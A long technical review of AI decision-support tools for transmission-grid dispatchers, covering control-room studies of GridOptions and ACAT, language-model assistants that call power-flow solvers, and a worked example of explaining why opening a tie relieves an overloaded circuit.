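The best evidence of how dispatchers examine a recommendation comes from recordings at TenneT. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of GridOptions in the control room with all eight of its users, who were senior dispatchers. They first worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Four had no trouble, two asked for help only with the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. In a questionnaire, they differed over how much transparency they needed.

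The researchers then recorded three of the eight using the tool freely on a few broader tasks. They chose two for their excellent results in the first round, so that unfamiliarity would not distort the measurements, and one with weaker results to see whether that made a difference. From the recordings they drew up a sequence of 20 steps, which falls into six stages:

1. The dispatcher decides to look for congestion on the next day, opens the tool, and selects the day and the version of the grid data.
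2. An overview table shows the default strategy, which in GridOptions means keeping every busbar coupler closed all day. The dispatcher reads it and finds the congested hours.
3. The dispatcher opens a detailed load-flow table, sees which grid elements are overloaded, and compares how heavily.
4. Having decided that the grid needs a remedy, the dispatcher adds the tool's own strategies to the overview table, compares them, and picks the best.
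5. The dispatcher opens the detailed load-flow table again, this time for the chosen strategy, and goes through the loading of the elements as before.
6. The dispatcher opens a drawing of the substation and reads off which switches have to move.

The dispatchers made a before-and-after comparison by hand, studying the overloads without the remedy and then returning to the same kind of table to study them with it. They were still interested in the individual elements even though the overview had already shown them which strategy looked best. Viebahn and colleagues noticed the repetition and suggest measuring such patterns in larger systems. It may also be a reason for designers to put the two tables side by side.

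The dispatchers looked at the switching itself last, and sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew which switches were involved. They probably knew this partly because of how TenneT introduced the tool. In its first deployment, GridOptions offered a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the developers planned to revise about once a month after going through new ones with the dispatchers. If that shortlist was still in use when the recordings took place, the three dispatchers were looking at strategies they already knew. Someone seeing a strategy for the first time might well start with the drawing.

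The recordings are less informative about contingencies. GridOptions can display the results of all N-1 calculations for a given hour, but none of the 20 steps is identifying the contingency that causes an overload. The dispatchers may have read it off the table while looking at the elements, or they may have been content to know that some contingency overloaded the line. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

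It is also hard to tell the dispatchers' habits from the effects of the tool's design. Their behaviour perfectly matched the sequence the designers had expected, and the three dispatchers hardly differed from one another. A tool that opens on an overview and puts the details behind it will tend to produce this order. But the dispatchers had asked for the overview, the detailed load-flow results and the substation drawings during development, so the choice of views is better evidence of what they want than the order in which they opened them.

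The most serious gap is that the test included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. The dispatchers also reported almost no workload. Their second visit to the load-flow table could have been a check careful enough to catch a bad strategy, or a routine glance at figures they expected to be fine, and the recording would look the same either way. If the tool had recommended something like opening the tie on a day when C's load was 510 MW, the A–B overload would have disappeared from the table and a new one would have appeared on the A–C pair. A test with bad recommendations could show whether a dispatcher at stage 5 would look beyond the line that needed help.

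### Showing the effect before the dispatcher confirms

In GridOptions, dispatchers have to find a strategy's effect in tables, whereas a demonstration assistant by the Viennese company enliteAI makes checking the effect a step in the procedure. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* introduced the assistant, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works in use. One component monitors the grid for limit violations and unexpected events. When it finds an unsafe state, such as a line about to exceed its thermal limit, the machine-learning agent searches for actions or sequences of actions that would remove the problem and presents a ranked list within three seconds. The dispatcher picks a candidate and tests its impact in a load-flow simulation. The assistant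 also takes into account whether the resulting grid would satisfy N-1. A candidate goes to the grid only after the dispatcher confirms it, and the display then shows the new state.

Fuxjäger and colleagues describe this as "projecting and explaining" the likely effect of a recommendation on the live system. They took the idea of projection from earlier research on the human role in automated grids. Their grid was simulated, with 118 substations, and they report no trial in which dispatchers used the assistant. However, the design agrees well with what dispatchers do in the TenneT recordings.

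The paper addresses the question about flows better than the question about contingencies. Its example of an unsafe state is a line expected to exceed its limit on the grid as it stands, and contingencies come in only later, as a safety check on the proposed result. In the worked grid, no line is expected to exceed its limit unless a contingency occurs, so an assistant would have to begin its explanation with "if an A–B circuit trips".

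In the same paper, Fuxjäger and colleagues computed switching plans for one set of forecasts and then applied them to four altered futures. In two of these, all wind output was 10% higher or lower than forecast. In the other two, it was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than 75% of the actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing. But a small share made congestion much worse, with overloads that the paper calls potentially disastrous, and a few did so even when the forecast was right. Those actions could look as good as the rest to a dispatcher who sees only one projected flow.

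enliteAI is now a partner, along with TenneT and RTE, in the European project AI4REALNET. The nearest thing to a successor is the project's AINETUS platform, which Bessa, in *AINETUS*, presents to an open-source foundation for energy software. Its interface has a live view of the grid, notifications about risks, and suggestions that a dispatcher can adopt. The platform's components include a module for predicting when the AI agent will fail and an "explainability dashboard", and the project planned to integrate them on a machine at RTE in April 2026, with releases continuing until March 2027. Bessa's slides don't mention projected flows beside each suggestion. They do mention a neural network that predicts line flows from the power entering and leaving the substations, trained to respect the conservation of power. If an interface used it to project the effect of an action, the dispatcher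 would be checking one learned model with another, and would still need a conventional study before switching.

Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, list three power-flow results that a dispatcher should be able to see: the grid before any remedial action, the grid after the switching actions alone, and the grid after switching combined with redispatch or other measures. Each should cover both the intact grid and the most severe contingency. When a plan combines switching with redispatch, the second result shows how much of the relief came from switching, and so whether the switching was worth doing. Gardner and colleagues based this list on the constraints on switching, and describe no interviews with dispatchers.

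Their prototype draws each affected substation before and after the action, with loadings, voltages and flow directions. It can't yet show the results for the severest contingency. For the tie, a dispatcher would therefore see only harmless loadings, with the A–B circuits falling from 67% to 44% and the A–C circuits rising from 40% to 48%. The drawing would not show the 107% that justifies the action or the 96% that results from it. Adding the severest contingency would supply both numbers, but the dispatcher would still need to see which contingency and which circuit each number belongs to, because the contingency and the circuit both change when the tie opens.

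### Is a simulated outcome an explanation?

The enliteAI developers count the projected effect as part of explaining a recommendation. A simulation that shows only the flow with the tie open, 160 MW after an outage, verifies that the action works but doesn't explain why. Showing the 192 MW expected without the action gives the dispatcher a reason to act, because it reveals the problem the action prevents. A dispatcher who also sees the 80 MW on the tie can work out the mechanism unaided.

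The comparison covers only one set of loads, but a good explanation would let the dispatcher judge other cases. In the worked grid, with B's load at 160 MW, the tie needs to be open once C's load passes 420 MW, because above that level the loss of one A–B circuit overloads the other. Opening the tie stops working once C's load passes 500 MW, because one A–C circuit can no longer carry that load alone. A dispatcher who knows this range can tell whether the recommendation will still work at the evening peak and when to close the tie again. A recommender could find the range by running enough single simulations, but the separate results would not make it explicit.

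TenneT's experience also suggests that load-flow results alone are not enough. Viebahn and colleagues designed GridOptions to display full load-flow results for every strategy, but they decided against offering a new set of strategies each day. One reason was that the daily computation could keep dispatchers waiting too long. They also judged that dispatchers have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before applying it, and that new ones every day could overload them. They report no measurement behind this judgement, but they worked closely with the users and had every reason to hope that the results would suffice.

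How much a simulated outcome explains also depends on how the recommender chose the action. GridOptions and ToOp rank candidates by calculated flows and the amount of switching, so the figures on the screen are close to the actual reasons for the choice, apart from the difference between the DC and AC calculations. The enliteAI agent learned from simulated experience which actions to try first, and the projected flows don't explain why that training favoured one candidate over another.

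Both kinds of recommender normally take the forecast loads as given, as do the dispatcher's own studies. If the forecast for C is 480 MW but the load is really 510 MW, the recommender and the dispatcher's study will both put the surviving A–C circuit at 96%, when the true figure will be 102%.

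## Does the reasoning agree with the physics and with operating practice?

Errors other than a wrong forecast are easier to catch. A dispatcher can ask whether the predicted flows obey the power-flow equations, whether the stated reason describes a real effect in the right direction and of roughly the right size, and whether the advice fits the names, procedures and limits used in the control room. Developers have put most of their effort into making the flows obey the equations.

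### A correct action with a false reason

Suppose a recommender proposes opening the tie in the worked grid. It correctly shows that, if one A–B circuit is lost, opening the tie reduces the flow on its twin from 192 to 160 MW. It gives this reason: "With the tie open, less power moves from the lost circuit to its twin."

The stated reason for opening the tie is backwards. Opening it raises the outage distribution factor from 0.6 to 1, so when one A–B circuit trips, its twin picks up 80 MW instead of 72. The action works because the A–B circuits stop carrying power for C.

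The false reason does no harm that day, but the dispatcher may remember it and apply it on another day. Suppose B's load is 240 MW and C's is 120 MW, so the tie carries power towards B. If one A–B circuit trips with the tie closed, the other will carry 168 MW, or 93% of its limit. The false reason would still favour opening the tie, which would raise that flow to 240 MW, or 133% of the limit.

The true reason provides a rule for both days. Write $P_B$ and $P_C$ for the two loads. After an A–B circuit trips, the other carries $(3P_B + P_C)/5$ with the tie closed and $P_B$ with it open, so opening the tie relieves it only if

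$$P_B < \frac{3P_B + P_C}{5} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P_C > 2P_B$$

C's load must be more than twice B's, which is also the condition for the tie to keep carrying power away from B after the loss.

A reason can also be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. After the loss, the tie carries 32 MW, and opening it takes 32 MW off A–B. A reason based on the tie's normal flow would wrongly give the relief as 80 MW. A dispatcher could catch this mistake from the display, which shows a drop from 192 to 160 MW. The mistake about the lost circuit's power is harder to catch, because the dispatcher also needs the flows from before the loss.

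### The ACAT trial

Advice can be physically sound and still be of little use in a control room. The fullest evidence comes from a trial of the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the US government laboratory that developed the tool. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives the longer account of the trial, and *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter one.

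ACAT proposes remedies for violations that would follow a contingency. It compares the grid after the contingency with known stable states and works out a series of changes that would bring it to one of them. ACAT then uses a neural network trained on simulated cases, not a power-flow solver, to predict whether those changes would cause new violations. It displayed the steps as text on a large monitor, and neither paper describes it giving reasons for them.

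The pandemic had made working dispatchers very hard to recruit, so the trial's one participant was a research engineer. He had a doctorate in power systems, had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. He sat in a replica control room with a printed operations manual and a commercial simulator on two consoles, one simulating the live grid and the other for studies. The grid was a standard test network with 118 buses, or connection points.

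After a day of training, the participant worked through seven scenarios, each with and without ACAT, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day. Each trial lasted about ten minutes. The researchers recorded his actions and his heartbeat, gave him questionnaires on trust and workload after each trial, and interviewed him.

His performance did not differ measurably with and without the tool. He removed every violation in most trials under both conditions. In four scenarios he took longer with ACAT than on his first attempt without it, but a statistical test found no significant effect of the tool on time. With one person and seven scenarios, the test could have detected only a very large effect. He also disregarded much of ACAT's advice, so in many trials he was using his own method even when he had the tool.

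In two scenarios he resolved the problem with less switching and redispatch when he had ACAT, and Wenskovitch and colleagues take this as a sign that it helped. But he had already solved one of those scenarios without it. He also ran more checks in both scenarios when ACAT was available, and still rated it below the manual.

The trust questionnaire used a five-point scale and covered five aspects of trust, such as reliability, technical competence and how understandable the tool was. His mean ratings of ACAT on these aspects ranged from 1.7 to 2.3, while he rated their importance to his trust between 3.0 and 4.0. Among the statements about understanding, he gave the lowest average score, 1.86, to "I understand how ACAT will assist me with decisions I have to make". He gave 2.57 to a statement about knowing what the tool would do next time. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he may have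 distinguished between understanding the system and understanding its value to him.

His complaints were mostly about practice. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while dispatchers know substations by name, so somebody would have to translate each step before acting on it. He said that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than carrying out a solution without it. ACAT also recommended load shedding, which means cutting off customers, far too often, although he solved every scenario without it. It recommended raising generation too rarely and never proposed switching a line or starting an idle plant.

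A recommendation can be physically correct and still be unacceptable under the operations manual. The manual allows load shedding for low voltage only if the voltage after the contingency would fall below 90% of normal and could collapse. If a contingency would leave a substation at 91%, shedding load there might restore the voltage as predicted, and "this raises the voltage" would be a true reason, but the manual would not allow it.

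Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that "it may not be enough to simply improve system transparency" and that developers should also improve the tool's performance. The trial did not compare a transparent ACAT with an opaque one, so they inferred this from the ratings and complaints. The inference is reasonable, because no explanation would have made unnecessary load shedding acceptable. A truthful account of how ACAT arrived at that advice might rightly have lowered the dispatcher's trust further. He also said he had seen too little of the tool to judge its reliability, which more training might have fixed.

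### Later trials

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, reports experiments with operations engineering staff on the same 118-bus grid. The recommender matches the description of ACAT. In 57% of scenarios, people needed no more continuous adjustment, such as changes in generation, with the tool than without it. In 83%, the person and the tool together needed less than the tool alone. People seem to have improved the tool's proposals more reliably than the tool improved theirs. These scores measure the remedy, so they can't show whether anyone found the reasoning sound.

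Neither experiment tested the tool with working dispatchers. Viebahn and colleagues did test GridOptions with them, but included no poor recommendations, which could have shown whether dispatchers notice a false reason. The PNNL control room has since turned to training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator sessions with operators from four utilities and a course on AI literacy, but no further trial of a recommender.

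Fallon's sessions provide direct evidence of what fits a control room because the researchers recorded what the operators said as they worked. One remarked, "We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV", which applies to a particular part of a particular grid. Fallon also lists uniform terminology and help files linked to alarms among the remedies for the operators' trouble with alarms. The participant in the ACAT trial similarly asked for substation names.

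### What a solver check guarantees

Unlike ACAT, most of the recommenders described earlier check their proposals with a conventional power-flow solver. A solver adjusts the voltages until the power at every bus nearly balances. The imbalance left at a bus is the mismatch, and a small mismatch at every bus means that the flows obey the power-flow equations. *GridMind* (2025) presents a language-model assistant for grid analysis that accepts a result only if the solver reports success and the largest mismatch is below 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on the usual base of 100 MVA.

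Such a check doesn't test the explanation, because the solver never receives it. The false reason for opening the tie would therefore pass along with the correct flows.

A developer could also test the explanation if it makes a comparison. "Less power moves to the twin" can be checked with two pairs of solver runs, before and after the loss, with the tie closed and with it open. The runs show 72 MW moving to the twin with the tie closed and 80 MW with it open, so the claim is false. Solver runs would also disprove a claim that opening the tie relieves A–B by 80 MW. This suggests limiting a recommender to reasons that more solver runs can confirm. That limit would exclude some useful explanations, such as a dispatcher's experience that a certain breaker is unreliable, but it would remove the errors that look most convincing beside correct figures.

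Checking a whole plan also does not show what each step contributes. In one ACAT scenario, the participant found a complete remedy on the study console but left out one step, switching a reactor, on the console that represented the live grid. He was confident that fewer actions would be enough, but violations remained. A sentence giving the voltage with and without the reactor might have changed his mind.

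Sometimes there is no solver result to check against. In the hardest ACAT scenario, with the grid possibly one contingency away from a blackout, the simulator's contingency analysis failed to converge. The participant had only the manual in one trial, and both the manual and ACAT in the other. A solver can fail for numerical reasons or because no stable state exists. If no stable state exists, that would be the most important thing to tell the dispatcher.

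Assistants handle such failures differently. GridMind may relax the solver's tolerances, switch to another algorithm or ask the user for clarification. Dispatchers should be able to see when a figure was obtained with relaxed tolerances. The assistant in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) is more cautious and reports the assessment as unavailable, never as zero violations.

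### Building the equations into the model

Another way to keep flows consistent is to train a neural network to respect the equations. Such models go by the name of physics-informed. During training, the developer penalises the network for breaking the equations as well as for missing the correct answers:

$$\text{training error} = \text{error in the predicted flows} + \lambda \sum_k r_k^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the mismatch at bus $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The trained network runs much faster than a solver, which helps when a recommender has to screen thousands of actions. But the penalty makes violations rare only in the states the network trained on and doesn't prevent them in others. The training data may not include the grid states that occur just after an unusual failure.

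It also matters which equations the developer includes, because a prediction can satisfy power balance and still miss an overload. In the worked grid with the tie closed and one A–B circuit lost, suppose a neural network predicts 170 MW on the surviving A–B circuit, 10 MW on the tie from B to C, and 235 MW on each A–C circuit. B receives 170 MW, passes on 10 and keeps the 160 it needs. C receives 470 MW from A and 10 over the tie, which makes its 480. The predicted flows balance, and 170 MW is below the surviving circuit's limit of 180, but the true flow on that circuit is 192 MW.

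The prediction breaks the other physical rule, which relates flows to voltage angles. With equal reactances, the tie must carry the difference between the flow on an A–C circuit and the flow on the A–B circuit, which here would be 65 MW, not 10. A network that learned only to conserve power could make this mistake and hide an N-1 violation. Predicting the angles and computing the flows from them avoids the mistake, because the flows then always agree with some set of angles. This approach can still leave a power mismatch at a bus, but that is easy to measure.

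A perfect model of the flows would correctly predict the effect of a change, but it would not explain why an action was chosen. With the tie closed, for instance, each extra megawatt of load at C adds 0.2 MW to the surviving A–B circuit after the loss. A developer could build true explanations from such figures, but they would not account for a choice that rests on a learned preference, like that of the enliteAI agent.

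### Language models that call a simulator

Since 2024, researchers have also built control-room assistants on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their explanations read fluently but can contain false statements, so the designers have the models call conventional simulation software for the calculations.

eGridGPT, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is an early example. As Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe the design, a dispatcher types a question and the language model drafts possible actions using live grid data. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, then tests the drafts, and the system discards those that fail or that could cause a major outage. The dispatcher sees only what is left and makes the decision. The report calls this approach "physics-informed", but the physics is in the simulator, not in the language model's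 training.

Choi and colleagues want explanations partly because dispatchers have to document and justify their actions. They also say that one advance still needed is an AI that can explain, as an engineer would, how it reached a suggestion. The one result they report is about matching equipment names, not recommending remedies. The same equipment often has different names and bus numbers in the real-time operations model and the planning model. The language model matched the two lists within a minute, which normally takes staff several weeks. The participant in the ACAT trial would have welcomed similar help with names.

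*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a later slide deck by Kroposki from the same laboratory, sketches an alarm assistant that suggests steps, such as rerunning the power flow, which the dispatcher can accept or decline. In the example, the assistant warns of a possible energy emergency, gives its reasons and shows the applicable reliability standard. A dispatcher can check a cited procedure by reading it, as AEMO's staff did with their own written procedures. The slides do not report a trial with dispatchers.

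Mylonas and colleagues have gone furthest in controlling the numbers their assistant reports. It works on a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses which analysis tool to run and refers to the results by label, and separate software fills in the values. If the model writes a number of its own, the software replaces the answer with a plain summary of the results. In one set of tests, every number in all 199 answers came from the analysis tools. Without the controls, this was true of 107 of the same model's 273 answers. A test program stood in for the operator, and no dispatchers took part.

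The guarantee covers where a number came from, and Mylonas and colleagues say that the number's physical validity is a separate matter. To reconstruct the grid at a given hour, their assistant divides the total measured load equally among all the load points in its model. In the worked grid, this would put 320 MW at each of B and C. The solver would then find 256 MW on the surviving A–B circuit with the tie closed and 320 MW with it open. The assistant could report, with every number traceable, that opening the tie makes the problem worse, even though opening it solves the problem with the actual loads.

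The guarantee also does not cover the words between the numbers, which the paper says remain "model text". The software would let through the sentence "less power moves from the lost circuit to its twin" because it contains no number.

GridMind gives the language model a larger part in the judgement. Its contingency agent simulates the loss of each element in turn, and the language model then ranks the contingencies by severity and writes a justification. The paper argues that validated figures keep the model from making things up and make its justifications auditable. The figures make it easier for a dispatcher to check a ranking, but the model could still misread them.

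As a counterexample, *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four language-model agents on planning problems, with solvers doing the calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, needed the fewest steps but failed to identify a critical contingency. The paper notes that any power engineer would treat a case with no feasible solution as worse than one that only makes redispatch more expensive, because infeasibility may lead to a blackout. The agent lacked this professional judgement, which a solver doesn't supply. The paper proposes adding more specific ranking criteria to the reference material that the agents consult.

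A solver can also confirm a remedy that a dispatcher would dislike. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, demonstrates an agent that simulates a line outage, finds that voltages are too high at two buses, lowers the voltage settings of two generators and reruns the power flow, which shows no violations. But the agent has set both generators to 1.05 times the nominal voltage, which is also the upper limit in its check. On a 230 kV grid that would be 241.5 kV, slightly above the level that Fallon's operator didn't like to exceed. The agent also refers to equipment by index numbers, which its developers would have to translate for a control room.

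*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of such assistants, asserts that power-system operators need to understand the "assumptions and computational path" behind a recommendation. It offers this as a design principle, not as something operators said. For the Greek assistant, the assumption about equal loads would certainly be worth showing. The computational path, meaning which tools ran and in what order, would help an engineer audit the result afterwards, but it would not explain to a dispatcher why opening the tie relieves A–B.

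Trainees may read more false reasons than anyone else and be the least able to spot them. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes an assistant that runs several simulation tools on request. It is meant partly for trainees, because experienced operators have little time to teach them. Trainees could explore the grid without first mastering each tool, and every flow they saw would come from a simulator. If the accompanying text gave the wrong reason for opening the tie, they could discover the error by simulating the loss of an A–B circuit with the loads reversed, but only if they thought to try it.

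## What else could be done, and why is it not recommended?

A dispatcher can accept all the figures and reasons for opening the tie and still prefer another remedy, because opening it leaves B without back-up and a different action might relieve the A–B circuit with less of a drawback. Asking a recommender "why not something else?" can produce two quite different answers, both called counterfactuals in the literature on explainable AI.

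### Different circumstances or different actions

An input counterfactual changes the circumstances. It is the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the model's output. An alternative action leaves the circumstances as they are and changes what the dispatcher does. Both follow from the earlier formula for the surviving A–B circuit with the tie closed:

$$F = 0.6P_B + 0.2P_C = 0.6 \times 160 + 0.2 \times 480 = 192 \text{ MW}$$

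The limit is 180 MW, so the flow has to fall by 12 MW. Each MW of load at C adds 0.2 MW to the flow, so the overload would disappear if that load were 60 MW lower. The input counterfactual is "there would be no overload if the load at C were 420 MW". A load of 140 MW at B would also remove the overload, because that is 20 MW lower and each MW there adds 0.6 MW to the flow.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on the measure. In megawatts, it is the 20 MW at B. As a share of each load, the two are equal, at 12.5%. If the software may change both loads and minimises the straight-line distance from the actual values, the result is 18 MW less at B and 6 MW less at C. These differences don't help a dispatcher, because customers decide how much power they draw.

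The same arithmetic applies to the alternative actions. Suppose that B and C each have a small gas plant with spare capacity. The dispatcher can order another 20 MW from the plant at B or another 60 MW from the plant at C, and reduce plant A's output by the same amount. Either action would also bring the flow on the surviving circuit down to 180 MW.

Input counterfactuals are still of some use in a control room. TenneT's dispatchers sometimes wait for the weather or the price to clear an overload, and a dispatcher considering this needs to know that C's load must fall to 420 MW. If that figure comes from a learned recommender, it needs checking, because the model may stop proposing to open the tie at a different load from the one that ends the overload.

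### What each option costs

The two redispatch options relieve the circuit equally, so the choice depends on price and on which plant's operator can be reached. Suppose a megawatt-hour from the plant at B costs €100 more than one from A, and a megawatt-hour from the plant at C costs €40 more. Redispatch then costs €2,000 an hour at B and €2,400 at C, because the plant at C has to produce three times as much for the same relief. Redispatch at C is cheaper only if its extra cost per megawatt-hour is less than a third of B's.

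| Option | Surviving A–B circuit after its twin trips | Extra cost | Supply to B if both A–B circuits fail | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the tie now | 160 MW (89%) | None for energy | Lost | One switching action, and another to restore the tie |
| 20 MW more at B | 180 MW (100%) | €2,000 an hour | Kept | Arranges output changes at A and B |
| 60 MW more at C | 180 MW (100%) | €2,400 an hour | Kept | Arranges output changes at A and C |
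| Open the tie only if an A–B circuit trips | 192 MW (107%) until the tie opens, then 160 MW | None for energy | Kept until the first trip | Prepares one switching action and may have to carry it out within minutes |

The table makes redispatch look better than it is, because the amounts shown would leave the circuit with no margin. To reduce the flow to 160 MW, as opening the tie does, the dispatcher would need to redispatch about 53 MW at B or 160 MW at C.

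The entries in the last column involve different amounts of work, which the table doesn't show. Koster describes redispatch at TenneT as involving lengthy communication with outside parties. When a threshold has been crossed but there is not yet an emergency, producers may refuse a request to reduce output, and the dispatcher then has to buy them out. The dispatcher can order them to reduce output only in an emergency. A plant may also have too little spare capacity. If B's plant could raise its output by only 15 MW, that would take 9 MW off the circuit, and removing the remaining 3 MW would require another 15 MW from C.

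The last option in the table depends on the brief overloads that the European rules allow. If the TSO had set a temporary limit of, say, 200 MW for 15 minutes, the dispatcher could leave the tie closed and open it only when needed. B would keep its back-up as long as both circuits were in service. The risk is that the switch might then fail to open.

A recommender could fail to propose that last option for several reasons, which call for different responses. If the software compares every post-contingency flow with a single limit, it will reject the option as a violation, and a dispatcher who knows of the temporary limit can overrule it. If the software tested the option and found it worse on some measure, the dispatcher can ask for the measure. If the software never included such actions in its search, the lack of a recommendation is not evidence against them. ACAT's user could not tell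 from the display whether the software had left line switching out of its search.

### How GridOptions builds a list of strategies

TenneT's GridOptions gives the dispatcher a set of plans for the day. Viebahn and colleagues call its method quality-diversity multi-objective optimisation.

"Multi-objective" means the software pursues several goals without a fixed rule for how much of one to give up for another. The five goals are low loading on the intact grid, low loading after any single contingency, few switching moments in the day, few open busbar couplers, and little switching in each change from one topology to the next. These goals conflict. Suppose C's load exceeds 420 MW only between 16:00 and 21:00. Keeping the tie open all day avoids switching during the day, while opening it at 16:00 and closing it at 21:00 takes two switching moments but leaves the grid in its normal layout for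 19 hours. Neither plan is better on every goal. Specialists call such plans Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available plan does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

To find these plans, the software first calculates approximate flows for every permitted layout at every time step. It discards layouts that have more than three open couplers, leave a busbar with fewer than two branches, or would let a contingency cut off part of the grid. It then favours the remaining layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.

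The software then treats the day as a route through a graph. Each point is a layout at a given hour, and each step to the next hour adds a penalty, which is a weighted sum of the five goals. The route with the lowest total penalty is a strategy. With a single switch and 24 hourly steps there are nearly 17 million possible routes, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one without listing them. The best route leaves the tie open all day if switching is weighted heavily, and opens it only for the evening if open couplers are weighted heavily. The software draws many sets of weights at random, keeps the best few routes for each, and adds the plans that hold one layout all day.

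This produces far more strategies than anyone could read, so the software thins them out with a "quality-diversity" method. It keeps good strategies of each kind, whereas an ordinary ranking might fill the list with near-copies of the best one. Two strategies differ in kind if they switch at different substations or at different times. The software groups the strategies by the substations they use, usually into four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy on each goal, the best on average, and a few that switch least often. The operational simulator then checks the remaining 20 to 30 strategies for the day with full AC calculations.

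The dispatcher sees one block of rows for each strategy. For every time step, the block shows the highest loading with and without a contingency, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers, with yellow and red marking the warning thresholds. The dispatcher can sort and filter the list. In the example that Viebahn and colleagues show, the default strategy leaves the grid overloaded for many hours, and an alternative that switches two substations in the morning removes the overload in all but one time step. They report that fairly simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

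"Diverse" therefore has a narrow meaning here, since all the plans rearrange substations. The first version of GridOptions offered no redispatch or line switching, both of which Viebahn and colleagues list as possible extensions, so it could not have proposed opening the tie itself. The filter also admits only layouts that keep the flows within limits. It would reject a layout that brought a line from 130% down to 105%, even if adding a little redispatch would make that layout the best remedy. The omission of redispatch matters less at TenneT than it might elsewhere because, as Koster notes, the 110 kV grid where the tool started has few redispatch possibilities. Westerbeck and colleagues, by contrast, intend ToOp's switching actions to reduce the overloads first and leave any remaining congestion to redispatch.

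The goals are also only rough measures of the concerns behind them. GridOptions counts every open coupler equally, whether or not a town depends on it for back-up supply. A dispatcher who wants to keep B's second route therefore has to notice its loss in the substation drawing.

In a later study with TenneT's participation, Groeneveld and colleagues extend the idea of a list by calculating every Pareto-optimal plan for their four goals. They present the resulting menu as a way for dispatchers to trade switching against security margin. On the one heavily congested day they examined, every plan without overloads required a sustained period away from the normal layout. The menu is useful in such a case because it shows dispatchers that further searching won't find an overload-free plan that stays closer to normal. The study can't show how often such cases occur, because it examined only one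 such day.

### Evidence for and against, in place of a recommendation

Two papers with TenneT co-authors describe GridOptions as a form of "evaluative AI", a term from Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

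Miller objects that most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, giving an answer and then justifying it. Even an explanation that compares options ("why this and not that?") gives only reasons for the recommended option and against the rest. In the worked grid, the dispatcher would learn from such an explanation that redispatch at B costs €2,000 an hour and leaves no margin, but not that redispatch keeps B's back-up, which might be the reason to choose it.

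The argument rests on two claims about people. The first is that a recommendation fixes a person's attention on one answer, which they either follow too readily or dismiss, and that explanations often fail to help because people don't engage with them. Miller cites experiments in which explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse, and a study in which expert board-game players mostly ignored both the AI's recommendations and the explanations. The second claim, which comes from research on experts at work, is that experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence on each in turn. The dispatcher whom Koster watched at TenneT worked in much this way.

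Experiments give the idea some support, though none of this evidence comes from control rooms. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with giving recommendations and with giving explanations without a recommendation. People who received evidence on each hypothesis were less likely to disregard the AI when it was right than people who received explanations alone. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an earlier result in which this kind of support improved decisions without slowing them. It also adds written descriptions of the evidence, because an earlier presentation "was not well understood".

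Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. Day-ahead planning fits fairly well, but responding to an alarm at 120% doesn't. People may also dislike the effort. In one experiment Miller cites, participants who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's relied slightly less on wrong advice, but they liked this method least, and their overall performance did not measurably improve.

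Comparing 25 GridOptions strategies, each with 24 hourly steps and four figures per step, means looking at 2,400 numbers before opening any detailed tables. Colours and sorting reduce the reading, but a dispatcher still has to understand a plan before using it, which is partly why TenneT began with a fixed shortlist. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, 2025) presents a method from enliteAI and TenneT that produces day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes, whereas the first version of GridOptions could take up to an hour. Faster software would shorten the wait, but dispatchers would still have to understand the plans and could have more unfamiliar ones to study.

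The label also fits GridOptions only in part, because GridOptions puts forward its own ideas instead of responding to the other person's, as Prudence does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest a future improvement that would let dispatchers enter their own remedial actions and compare them with the tool's. Dispatchers already have something like Prudence in the power-flow study, which tests whatever they enter and never proposes anything, but they lack a source of options they wouldn't have thought of. A tool that followed Miller strictly would wait for the dispatcher's hypothesis and so wouldn't provide those options. It therefore seems sensible for the software to propose several plans and the dispatcher to judge them, as in GridOptions.

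### Asking for the price of a different choice

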